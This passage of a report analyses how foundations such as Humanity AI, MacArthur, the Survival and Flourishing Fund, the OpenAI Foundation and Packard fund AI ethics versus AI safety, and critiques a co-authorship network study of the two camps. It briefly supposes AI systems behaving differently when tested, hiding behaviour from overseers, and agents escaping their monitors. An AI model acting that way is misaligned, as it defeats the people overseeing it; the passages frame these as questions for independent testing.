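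Partnership on AI has the best claim to cover both fields. It brings AI companies together with researchers and advocates, and its current work includes how to assess AI agents early enough to take precautions and regulate them (Partnership on AI, 2026), which a safety laboratory might also study. But it also works on how AI can raise workers' incomes and how people can tell what is authentic, and Humanity AI didn't reserve its grant for any of these topics. The Council on Foreign Relations is harder to judge because "consequential AI issues" could mean anything from export controls to human extinction.

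The Center for Democracy and Technology also works on AI regulation, which can matter to both camps. For instance, a law requiring independent audits could help people who face biased decisions and make it harder for a developer to hide a dangerous model. But Humanity AI said it made the grant to protect civil rights and liberties, so any benefit to AI safety would be a side effect.

Humanity AI's grants to DAIR and AI Now are the clearest evidence that the pooled fund favors the AI ethics camp. DAIR's founder, Gebru, distrusts the language of AI safety, and AI Now wants the public to have power over AI companies. Both groups can do valuable work without the safety camp's approval, and a funder trying to bridge the divide would have good reason to support them. But it would also need to support at least one group in the safety camp, which Humanity AI has not yet done.

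The fund also relied heavily on organisations its members already knew. A few months before the launch, John Palfrey's essay *Future Problem-Solving* (2025) listed DAIR, Data & Society and TechEquity among the groups working towards a fairer approach to AI. Palfrey is the president of MacArthur, one of the coalition's two chairs, and all three groups received money or a leading role in the first round. AI Now and the Pulitzer Center also have direct grants from MacArthur. Established grantees are a sensible choice for a new fund without a director, but choosing them makes the fund unlikely to support a field in which few of its members have experience.

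### MacArthur's aligned grants

The MacArthur Foundation's aligned grants total $10 million across eight organisations. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics received $2 million each. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million each, and Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each.

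Three of these grants, worth $5 million together, could touch on catastrophic risks. AI Now's is for work on national security and AI, New America's is for an international dialogue on "shared AI challenges", and Brookings's is to help decision-makers weigh AI's benefits and risks. They make MacArthur's own giving look more open to AI safety than the pooled fund, though MacArthur describes each grant in one sentence and doesn't mention loss of control or extinction in any of them. The national security research, for example, could just as easily be about whether armed forces should buy unreliable software from AI companies.

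The other grants are easier to classify. Equitable Growth will measure AI's effects on workers and the economy, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group will build AI infrastructure for civil society. The London School of Economics will hold a forum on AI and social science. The forum could introduce social scientists to safety researchers if its organisers invited both, although MacArthur didn't ask for this in its description.

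Most members haven't labelled their aligned grants so clearly. In September 2026, for example, Mellon gave Emory University $1.8 million to support a network of AI researchers in Atlanta and expand "ethical, human-centered" research. The award would fit Humanity AI's areas, but the summary of *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (Emory News, 2026) doesn't connect it to the coalition. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Mellon counts it towards the $500 million.

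At the launch, the founders planned to fund AI Now, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Berkeley Labor Center. Of these three, only AI Now received pooled money in the first round in May, though members may have funded the other two themselves. The Electronic Privacy Information Center works on privacy and the Berkeley Labor Center on AI's effects on workers, both subjects close to AI ethics.

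### A director and an open call

Humanity AI appointed Beth Goldberg as its first executive director on 29 July 2026. She had spent eight years leading research and development at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free and open-source technology. Before that she worked on human rights and access to information at the advocacy groups Article 19 and Freedom House. Her best-known project with Jigsaw used AI to run a digital town hall in Bowling Green, Kentucky, which she designed with residents and elected officials.

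Jawando praised Goldberg's "gift for convening the unlikely allies", which could help if Humanity AI wanted to bring the AI ethics and AI safety camps together. But so far, the groups she has brought together are officials, technologists, advocates and members of the public. Her influence on the coalition's priorities is still hard to judge, because the notice of her appointment, Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026), already gave the subjects and budget of the coming open call.

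The call opened on 10 September with $10 million for education, labour and economy, and the humanities, arts and culture. It left out democracy and security, the two Humanity AI areas where a proposal on controlling advanced AI might have fitted. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and last up to three years. Applicants must be based in the United States, and the people most affected by the technology must define each project's goals and lead the work.

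Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) lists three approaches. Communities can try to change the rules for AI. For example, workers might organise around enforceable standards for its use on the job. Communities can also build technology on their own terms, or challenge AI they don't want, such as a system for monitoring employees. The call excludes projects that are only research, as well as those mainly meant to teach people to use AI or to spread particular tools.

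Most AI safety laboratories would struggle to meet these terms, because they mainly do research and choose their questions for scientific reasons. They could still join someone else's project. Humanity AI will pay for technical work, including audits to check that AI systems "work as intended", which is close to a definition of AI safety. For example, if a nurses' union suspected that its members' scheduling software gives worse shifts to people who take sick leave, it could lead an audit and hire a safety laboratory to find out whether the software behaves differently when it is being tested. The terms would allow this partnership but don't encourage it, and the union could meet them just as well by working with an ethics group.

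Leclerc's study of racial bias in a lending model would do worse, even though MacArthur's definition of security covers credit decisions. Humanity AI's first call for applications left out security and excluded pure research, so the study would have been ineligible on both grounds, whatever reviewers thought of its method. Leclerc's prediction that such a project would fit neither side's forms was right for this call, though the next one could have different terms.

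Humanity AI doesn't appear to have announced any awards since applications closed in October. It doesn't appear to have announced any new members either, although from the start it expected to expand. In its press release for the call, Humanity AI listed the same ten founding partners as at the launch. A list of founders might leave out foundations that joined later, but Humanity AI also described itself as an initiative of ten philanthropies on the call's web page.

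The pooled fund has awarded or set aside $18 million, including the whole open call, and MacArthur's aligned grants bring the total to $28 million. After more than a year, that is less than 6 percent of the pledge. An even pace would have required about $100 million by then. Aligned grants that aren't labelled as such might account for some of the gap. Humanity AI may also plan to spend more in later years, now that it has a director.

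### Other coalitions of 2025

Two other large coalitions announced in 2025 included little or no AI safety in their plans. Current AI brought together governments, technology companies and foundations, including MacArthur, with an initial $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* lists its three areas as access to data, open technology, and accountability through auditing and public oversight. Audits can expose dangerous behaviour as well as unfair decisions, so Current AI could fund some safety work, but catastrophic risk isn't one of its stated concerns. NextLadder Ventures, whose backers include the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group, has $1 billion to spend over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, social workers, parole officers and others who help people in difficulty. This is mostly the use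 of AI for social purposes, which is neither AI ethics nor AI safety.

The older European AI & Society Fund is closer to AI ethics than either of them. It awards grants to groups that want to influence AI policy and hold AI developers to account. The fund says it has given €13.6 million across 27 countries since 2020. Distributing that much took several years, so Humanity AI's early pace isn't unusual for a pooled fund and is slow only relative to the size of its pledge.

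### Whether Humanity AI spans the divide

The best argument that Humanity AI supports both AI ethics and AI safety is its breadth. Omidyar's definition of security could include catastrophic attacks, Partnership on AI works on assessing AI agents, and Packard funds safety research separately. With ten members and five areas, the coalition could easily fund a safety laboratory.

The pooled fund hasn't yet reached even the first level of cross-funding. At most $1 million of its first $8 million might have supported safety work, and that assumes the Council on Foreign Relations and Partnership on AI spend their entire grants on it. Packard, a coalition member, does reach that level, but through its own grants, which shouldn't count as an achievement of the coalition.

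Humanity AI's founders could fairly reply that they never promised to fund both camps. They wanted a counterweight to AI companies. Palfrey told Fast Company that even MacArthur's entire $9 billion in assets wouldn't come close to what the companies and their investors were spending. The coalition's $500 million was only a quarter of the first investment round of one start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. With so much less money, it made sense to fund advocates, journalists and workers' groups that could influence how governments and employers use AI. The May grants fit that purpose, and by that standard the lack of safety research isn't a failure.

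This is a good defence of the grants, but it involves conceding that Humanity AI isn't a case of cross-funding. The goal of creating a counterweight doesn't explain the absence of safety work either. An independent laboratory that tests whether a company can control its models is also a check on that company, which has a strong incentive to exaggerate how safe its products are. Many safety researchers want outsiders to have more power over developers, which is close to what Humanity AI wants.

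Katy Knight, who runs the Siegel Family Endowment, gave a reason for preferring other kinds of work. She wrote in the endowment's *Who Controls AI?* that AI's future "isn't a technical problem to be solved by engineers" but a democratic one. She is right that engineers shouldn't decide whether a school district uses AI to grade essays. But whether a model hides its behaviour from the people overseeing it is a technical question, and a community that wants control over AI needs to know the answer.

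Palfrey's essay justifies the focus differently, by a division of labour in which existential questions about AI are "worthy of attention" but "well-covered elsewhere". This is weak evidence about his plans for Humanity AI, because he was only explaining the scope of the essay. He also set aside the concentration of power in a few companies, which became one of the coalition's main concerns. He doesn't seem opposed to funding work on catastrophes. In the same essay, he called nuclear weapons an existential threat and recommended unofficial dialogues between countries to reduce it, much like the dialogues on AI safety that Packard supports.

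The division is a sensible way to allocate money. Coefficient expects to give $1 billion in 2026, so another $500,000 would barely change the budget for AI safety, but it is more than an eighth of what DAIR raised to start its work. However, if each foundation funds whatever the other side neglects, researchers in the two camps will still depend on different donors, which Leclerc blames for keeping them apart.

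## Safety funders that widened their giving, and organisations paid by both sides

Some donors have given money across the division between AI ethics and AI safety. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly spends Jaan Tallinn's money on reducing existential risk, added a "fairness" track to its yearly grant round. The OpenAI Foundation supports community groups as well as research on controlling AI models. On the ethics side, the Packard Foundation has helped to pay for meetings of AI safety scientists. A few organisations also seem to have raised money from funders on both sides. But little of this money has gone to AI ethics, and the best-documented of these organisations works only on safety.

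### How the fairness track works

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited twelve evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to help Tallinn choose his grants. Six worked on the main track, three on fairness and three on freedom. The fund had used the same tracks a year earlier, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The fairness track was for work on how people could use AI "to empower the disempowered", and the fund warned in its call for applications that AI might concentrate wealth and power. The freedom track was for work on preventing governments, companies or anyone else from using AI to gain too much authority.

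The Survival and Flourishing Fund separated the tracks for political reasons. Its *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that left-leaning or right-leaning groups tend to champion particular values, which can then lose out when reviewers need bipartisan agreement. The fund wanted strong supporters of each value to apply and to be reviewed by people who shared it. It was concerned more with the divide between left and right than with the one between AI ethics and AI safety. It calls fairness and freedom moral imperatives in their own right and also "an indispensable stepping-stone to mitigating future risks to humanity".

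An applicant first needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration. This is a quick preliminary award from people whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund has selected. The recommenders on all three tracks can then consider the application. They estimate how much good each additional dollar would do, which economists call a marginal utility function. For example, a recommender might think that a laboratory's first $100,000 would pay for an essential engineer and the next $100,000 for something less useful. Tallinn similarly estimates how much he values letting each recommender direct more of his money.

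After the recommenders discuss and revise their estimates, the fund's software simulates many ways of delegating the money and produces a list of grants, which Tallinn can adjust. Part of the money is allocated according to an average of all the recommenders' estimates. The fund designed the process to favour applications that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable.

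A researcher who studies bias can therefore get funding without convincing the people who usually approve work on catastrophic risk. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University was due to receive $170,000 in general support. All of it was to come from the fairness recommenders, and none from the main track, the freedom track or the average.

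This partly solves the problem with reviewers that Leclerc described. Ethics and safety researchers fill in the same form, and at least three of the people reading it care about fairness. The Speculation Grant could still be an obstacle. The fund reports that over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, but this doesn't show how many ethics groups failed to get one, or never applied to a fund known for its interest in extinction risk.

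### What the fairness track paid for

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million in grants in 2025. The fairness recommenders directed $1.8 million of this, or 5 percent, although the fund had planned for $2 million to $4 million. The freedom recommenders had the same planned budget but directed $14.0 million. The fund hasn't explained the difference. Tallinn may have placed more value on the freedom recommenders' judgement, or the fairness recommenders may have seen fewer applications that they thought deserved large sums.

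Fairness looks more important when grants are counted by the tracks applicants chose. Applicants could ask to be considered by the fairness track, the freedom track or both. Those who chose fairness alone received $3.6 million and those who chose both received $10.7 million, together 42 percent of the round. But applicants had little reason not to choose both. The fund also cautions that recommenders often supported applications meant for other tracks, which makes the divisions less meaningful. For instance, the freedom track's largest grant was $1.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

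The fairness recommenders supported 21 applicants. The table lists the nine that received more than $100,000 each. Together they received 84 percent of the track's money.

| Recipient | From the fairness track | Total from all tracks | Fairness share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $318,000 | $756,000 | 42% |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | $195,000 | 100% |
| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab | $170,000 | $170,000 | 100% |
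| FAR.AI | $170,000 | $919,000 | 18% |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $154,000 | $311,000 | 50% |
| Collaboration with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity | $141,000 | $141,000 | 100% |
| AI Standards Lab and Holtman Systems Research | $131,000 | $328,000 | 40% |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $116,000 | $149,000 | 78% |
| Centre for AI Security and Access | $111,000 | $325,000 | 34% |

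All nine grants are for general support, so their stated purpose doesn't place them in either field. Judging by the recipients' work, only Wang's is clearly for AI ethics. The AI & Democracy Foundation is closer to public-interest AI. FAR.AI, where the AI2050 fellow Adam Gleave works, and the Centre for the Governance of AI are established safety organisations that already had support from elsewhere in the round.

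The track probably mattered most to the three recipients that got nothing from anyone else. Together they received $506,000, or 1.5 percent of the round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside tally, puts 86 percent of the round's money, about $29.5 million, in AI. Wang's grant was 0.6 percent of that AI total.

The choice of reviewers is unlikely to explain these results. The fairness recommenders were Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár, and the last two wrote the study of the divide discussed earlier. The most likely reason the three still gave most of their money to governance and safety groups is that few ethics groups applied. They may also have preferred organisations whose work concerned both fairness and advanced AI. A list of unsuccessful applicants would help to settle this, but the fund doesn't publish one.

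The Survival and Flourishing Fund continued its tracks in 2026, again planning $2 million to $4 million for fairness, with three recommenders. The main round was far larger than planned, but it isn't clear how much of the increase the fairness recommenders directed. The fund also opened separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with about the same budget as the fairness track, to reach work it had seldom supported.

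The climate round shows that a donor can fund work on the other camp's subject without sharing its view. The fund wrote in its call for applications that AI's effect on the environment is "currently tiny on a global scale", though it could grow. Many AI ethics researchers consider this effect a serious present harm, and the AI Now Institute's grant from Humanity AI is partly for work on it. Someone could apply to Tallinn's fund with a project on data centres and emissions, but the donor would be sceptical.

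### The OpenAI Foundation's two programmes

The OpenAI Foundation is potentially a much larger source of money for both camps. The New York Times valued the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations that year, according to a tax filing the newspaper obtained.

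The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports that the Foundation awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025. That amount is close to the Foundation's total giving for 2025, which suggests that nearly all the money went through this fund and almost none went to AI safety research.

The People-First AI Fund later gave out another $9.5 million, and in October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes three priorities: community services, arts and culture, and local journalism. JustFix, in New York, is exploring AI tools that would help renters understand their rent records and deal with eviction. The Nashville Jazz Workshop wants to make its concert archive searchable. The Rural Opportunity Institute used AI for office work and helped partner schools double the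 public health insurance money they received for student mental health services.

These projects may do a lot of good, but few are about AI ethics, because they mostly help people use AI. JustFix comes closest because it works with renters, who may also face the screening algorithms that a Mozilla grantee investigated, but its aim is to use AI on the renters' behalf. Some of these projects might not have qualified for Humanity AI's open call.

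The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI products or none. A local newspaper could use its grant to investigate a biased welfare algorithm or to investigate OpenAI. This freedom is valuable, but it means we can't tell from the list of recipients how much AI ethics work the fund will support.

The Foundation's AI safety work is part of a separate programme on "AI resilience". Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this programme, but he didn't name the recipients. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The work on models is meant to "solidify humanity's control" of them, which is AI safety in the strictest sense.

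The OpenAI Foundation's work on young people could include AI ethics, since it will support independent research on how AI affects children's learning, development and relationships. The Foundation is also developing a programme on jobs and the economy, which Zaremba considers part of the same agenda. These two areas are a better reason than the community fund to think the Foundation might support both AI ethics and AI safety. Whether it does will depend on the grants, because a study of whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier would count as AI ethics but a project to help teenagers find jobs with AI wouldn't.

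### Whether the two programmes touch

The OpenAI Foundation presents resilience and civil society as separate priorities, and its hiring suggests that specialists will run at least the safety grants. In its job advert *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the foundation wanted a "founding grantmaker" with at least three years of experience in AI safety to fund independent testing, industry standards and basic research on how to understand and control models. The job includes building relationships with safety organisations, academics, AI companies' safety teams and other funders, a list that doesn't include community groups or civil rights organisations.

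A specialist is a reasonable choice, because someone has to judge whether a test for deception works. But a tenants' group with a grant from the community fund and a laboratory with a grant for model safety would deal with different staff, under different priorities. Neither programme's terms provide for introducing them to each other. If the laboratory wanted to test how a housing chatbot behaves with real renters, it would have to find the tenants' group itself.

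The resilience programme's beginnings show a small link between the camps. Zaremba thanks Divya Siddarth, who helped to frame Mozilla's meeting on safety and openness. Omidyar supports Siddarth's Collective Intelligence Project. Siddarth is best known for work on giving the public a say in how AI behaves. The essay calls for "public infrastructure" and broad safety standards, but public participation isn't one of its four areas.

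### The tie to an AI company

Ethics researchers have a more basic reason to be wary of the OpenAI Foundation, since its wealth is almost entirely a stake in an AI company. The Foundation controls OpenAI, and largely the same people govern both. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a scorecard by critics of the company's 2025 restructuring, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. One of them is an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline that OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general. Two finance executives who joined that July sit on both boards.

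According to the scorecard, the Foundation met the minimum requirement for independence but not its intent. People who had been campaigning for stronger safeguards wrote the scorecard, so its harsh grade is no surprise, but the count of directors is factual and supports their main concern. Directors who owe a duty to the company's investors also decide how the charity spends its money.

The programme officer will make recommendations to the Foundation's board, so people who help run OpenAI will probably have the final decision on grants to those who test its models. If an independent laboratory wanted $5 million to find out whether OpenAI's agents could escape their monitors, and it found that they could, the result might delay a product and reduce the value of the Foundation's stake. The directors might approve the grant anyway, and the company could benefit from finding the flaw early.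 But critics would have reason to question the laboratory's independence, and it would need firm rights to publish its findings.

The community grants raise a milder version of the problem. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, estimates that American newsrooms have received $25 million in OpenAI cash, partly through the community fund, making OpenAI the country's leading corporate supporter of journalism. Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica and has consulted for two of the intermediaries that distribute this money. He wants newsrooms to be "clear eyed" about the source, though he doesn't think they should vet their donors' business practices and doesn't object to how they are using the grants.

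Newsrooms are unusual grantees because they may have to report on the company behind the grant. Unrestricted terms make that easier. Most of the 2026 recipients also hadn't received money from the fund before, so few can have come to rely on it. A group like DAIR would probably still refuse, because this donor governs a large technology company. If such groups stay away, the Foundation could fund both safety research and work on AI's present harms while including hardly any of the ethics camp's main critics of the industry.

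### Packard's grants to both camps

The clearest case of a public-interest funder supporting AI safety is much smaller. The Packard Foundation cut its yearly support for the International Dialogues on AI Safety from $300,000 to $150,000 in 2026. It also moved this support to its regular budget for democracy and rights. The cut might mean that Packard was losing interest, or the move might mean that the dialogues had become a permanent part of that budget at a lower level.

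In 2026 the Packard Foundation also gave $150,000 from the same funding area to the Council on Foreign Relations for LEAD AI, the council's initiative on AI and security. The foundation's *Council on Foreign Relations* describes the grant as support for discussions among government, civil society and academic leaders, particularly about "ethics of AI used in war and surveillance". Packard therefore made two grants of the same size that year, one about catastrophic risk and the other about harms closer to the ethics side's concerns.

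Both grants pay for influential people to meet and discuss the dangers of AI. Packard could have asked the two groups to meet each other, perhaps to discuss autonomous weapons, which could plausibly misidentify civilians or become impossible for their operators to control. Neither grant's description mentions such a plan, so Packard appears to fund the two groups separately.

Humanity AI's grant to LEAD AI is vaguely worded, but Packard, a member of the coalition, described its own grant to the initiative more specifically. Packard's description makes it less likely that Humanity AI's money will pay for work on loss of control, though other donors may have different purposes.

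### Organisations with money from both sides

Packard and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also appear to have funded the same organisation. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* page lists two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum, which seems to be the organiser of the dialogues that Packard supports. Encode and EleutherAI are also said to have received money from both Omidyar and safety funders, but the evidence for them is less complete.

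| Organisation | Money from safety funders | Money from public-interest foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 from Open Philanthropy | $450,000 from Packard, 2025 and 2026 |
| Encode | $250,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $516,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Omidyar, amount and date unconfirmed |
| EleutherAI | Open Philanthropy, amount and date unconfirmed | Omidyar, amount and date unconfirmed |

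The Safe AI Forum is the only one of the three with confirmed amounts from both sides. Packard supplied 28 percent of the combined sum, enough to matter to a small organisation. But both donors funded the same kind of safety work, and the forum didn't have to add anything about bias or labour to win Packard's support. The funders share common ground here, though their grants probably bring few ethics researchers into the discussions.

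Encode has itself worked on both AI ethics and AI safety. It began in 2020 as Encode Justice, a student campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, a classic AI ethics issue. In 2024 it co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The other co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the California arm of the Economic Security Project, whose work on AI governance Omidyar has supported. The governor vetoed the bill.

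The timing of the grants makes it hard to credit shared funding for that cooperation. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) dates the institute's $250,000 grant to 1 February 2025, months after the veto, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $516,000 came later still. Earlier grants could have helped, including any from Omidyar, but the two confirmed ones look more like a reward for what Encode had already done. Both were for general support, which lets Encode move staff between issues and doesn't tie either donor to a particular campaign.

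The freedom recommenders directed $504,000 of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant to Encode, and the main track directed $12,000. The fairness recommenders gave Encode nothing, despite its origins in a campaign about justice. They may have expected other recommenders to support it and saved their smaller budget for applicants like Wang. Encode's largest confirmed grant therefore came mostly from recommenders whose main subject was the concentration of power. Public-interest foundations also worry about that, and the two camps may find it an easier subject to share than bias or extinction.

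An Omidyar grant to Encode wouldn't by itself show that Omidyar funds AI safety. Encode works on several issues, and the grant could have been for its campaigns on deepfakes or young people.

The same caution applies to EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open AI models. Researchers in both fields use its work. For example, the 2023 paper that introduced its Pythia models reports experiments on how they memorise text and how changes to their training data could reduce gender bias. Omidyar might value such models because they weaken large companies' control of the technology, while a safety funder might want them for research on what happens inside a model. Both could value the same work without coordinating. Neither grant's terms are confirmed, so it would be wrong to attribute any particular piece of EleutherAI's research to joint support.

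Tallinn's fund makes matching pledges, which could lead to more shared grantees. About $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations were pledges of this kind, which it pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI could claim up to $696,000 at 25 cents for each outside dollar, so it had to raise nearly $2.8 million to get the full amount. The fund wants its grantees to have a wider range of donors. Money from Ford or Packard would presumably qualify for the match, but so would money from another safety donor, which is probably easier for a safety organisation to find.

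### Looking for Humanity AI's grantees in a safety fund's list

Humanity AI counts 12 organisations among the first it supported, including both partners in AI Civics, the project for which Data & Society (2026) expects to receive $2 million. If ethics and safety funders often choose the same organisations, some of the 12 should also have received safety money.

None of the 12 appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2025. The list is fairly broad, as it includes think tanks, university groups and advocacy organisations as well as technical laboratories, and it has a track for fairness.

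This result covers only one safety funder in one year. The fund published most but not all of its recommendations, and some may never have become grants. Organisations also have to apply, so those missing from the list may not have applied, and a group like DAIR may well not have wanted to.

The figure also doesn't represent the safety side as a whole. Coefficient gave more than ten times as much as Tallinn's fund in 2025, and its support for even one of the 12 would change the result. A complete test would need the full grant records of Coefficient and the Future of Life Institute, along with the other years of Tallinn's fund. Even then, the count would probably be too low, because Coefficient's public database is incomplete. Partnership on AI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which both work on rules for AI companies, seem more likely to appear in those records than Kinfolk Tech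 or Student Defense.

Both sides also fund journalism. Tallinn's fund recommended $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in 2025, including $48,000 from the fairness track. Humanity AI gave $500,000 to the Pulitzer Center, which Ford was already supporting separately. The Ford Foundation's *Pulitzer Center on Crisis Reporting* describes a $525,000 grant to train 1,000 journalists to cover AI in more depth, with the aim of turning policy debates towards "real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios".

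That wording comes close to the distraction argument. Ford wanted better reporting, but it also wanted lawmakers to hear less about the kind of danger that most worries Tallinn. It approved the grant in April 2024, when a swarm of AI agents breaking into another company's systems was still hypothetical. A journalist could learn from both centres, and good reporting on Hugging Face would now satisfy both donors. But when Ford added $250,000 to the grant in May 2025, it was still funding one side of the argument about which AI stories matter.

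## Whether researchers from the two camps work together

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety rarely write papers together. In the largest study of this, Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five collaborations stay inside one camp. Co-authorship is a good test of integration because people who write a paper together usually have to agree on a question and a method. The study does find a divide, but some of its best-known numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, and it can't show whether funders made any difference.

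### How the study sorted papers and people

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published by 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language technology in general. The others are FAccT and AIES, the main conferences for AI ethics, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact". They then used a language model to remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

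Each paper's score is the share of its keyword matches that came from the safety list. A score of 1 means the paper was purely about safety, 0 means it was purely about ethics, and anything in between means it was mixed. Each author's score is calculated the same way, using all of their papers. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these, 1,233 were pure safety authors, 1,003 were pure ethics authors and 2,328, or 51 percent, were mixed.

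A deeply divided field would not usually have so many people in the middle. Some of them may work on both subjects, but the keywords are also broad. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could easily appear in a paper about fairness. In a trial on 225 papers, the safety keywords matched 41 percent of the papers they should not have matched, and the ethics keywords matched 56 percent. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the scores still depended on the keywords.

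### Homophily

Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. In a hypothetical network of six researchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe work on AI safety, and Dev, Ella and Femi work on AI ethics. Each pair of safety researchers has written a paper together, which makes three links. Dev has written one paper with Ella and another with Femi, which makes two more. Chloe and Dev have also written a paper together. Five of the six links join members of the same camp, so homophily is 83 percent.

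In the real network, 83.1 percent of links were between researchers in the same camp. Random pairing would have produced only about half, so researchers seem to have a strong preference for their own side. Of the links that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2 percent. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the camps counts against each of them.

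The mixed authors make the figure harder to interpret. The three percentages are consistent with a count that puts every author in one of two camps. But under the scoring rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because that paper would need to score both 1 and 0. So the links between camps must involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side. They don't explain how they assigned them, and a different method could have produced a different result.

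The scoring also makes co-authors look alike. Chloe's label depends partly on the papers she wrote with Ana and Ben, and so do theirs. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by randomly shuffling the labels among authors, and found significantly more homophily in the real network than in the shuffled ones. But shuffling also removes the resemblance that comes from sharing a paper, so the check can't separate this effect from a real preference for working within one's own camp. It would be better to label each pair of co-authors using only papers they didn't write together.

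Any measure of collaboration between the two camps needs a baseline, because scientists usually work with people in their own specialism. Researchers in computer vision and speech recognition might also work mostly within their own fields without any quarrel. Leclerc offers Brazilian science as a baseline, with 35 percent of collaborations crossing disciplines, but acknowledges that this figure isn't directly comparable with the one for the two camps. Two neighbouring fields within AI would make a better baseline.

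### Bridge authors

A bridge author is a researcher whose co-authorships connect the two camps. In the invented network, Chloe and Dev are the bridge authors. The shortest path from Ana to Ella, for example, goes through both. Roytburg and Miller found that 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the real camps passed through the best-connected 1 percent of authors.

In many networks, a few prolific people account for much of the connection, so this pattern doesn't necessarily mean the network is fragile. Roytburg and Miller therefore compared their network with two randomized versions. In one they shuffled the labels, and in the other they redrew the links at random but kept each author's number of links the same.

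| Share of shortest paths between the camps | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 1%, after removing 100 authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |

Shuffling is the more useful comparison because it keeps the co-authorship network the same and changes only who belongs to which camp. When the camps are shuffled, 52.9 percent of the paths still run through the top 1 percent of authors, so the divide between ethics and safety adds about five percentage points. Most of the concentration comes from the structure of AI research in general, in which some senior people have a great many co-authors.

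The zeros probably arise because the top 1 percent of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so removing the 100 best-connected authors leaves nobody in that group for a path to pass through. The shuffled network gives the same zero. Paths between the camps survive the removal, since 81.8 percent of them still run through the top 5 percent. The zeros have confused some readers, including Leclerc, who took them to mean that the camps would be completely disconnected without the top bridge authors. Roytburg and Miller invite this reading by writing that the most central paths "vanish entirely".

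A funder might see the 58.0 percent as a reason to support a few dozen bridge authors. That could be worthwhile if they want to do joint research, but many of them may connect the camps only because they run large laboratories whose students have different interests.

### Steps between researchers

The study also measured how many steps separate one researcher from another. The invented network has nine possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. In five of them, the two researchers are at most two steps apart: Chloe and Dev, Chloe and Ella, Chloe and Femi, Dev and Ana, and Dev and Ben.

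In the real network, 16.9 percent of cross-camp pairs of researchers were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled, a statistically significant difference. Within the camps, the figure was 23.6 percent for safety pairs but only 15.0 percent for ethics pairs. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly less likely to be within five steps of another ethics researcher than of a safety researcher, which suggests that AI ethics is itself quite scattered and less tightly connected than AI safety. By seven steps, the gap between cross-camp pairs and the average pair inside a camp had shrunk to one percentage point and was no longer statistically significant.

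The 21.5 percent baseline may also be too high. Shuffling only the pure safety and pure ethics authors should have given about 18.6 percent, the average of the three observed figures weighted by the number of pairs. The higher baseline probably includes mixed authors, who are likely to have more papers and more links. If so, the gap due to the divide is closer to two percentage points than five.

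### What the two camps write about

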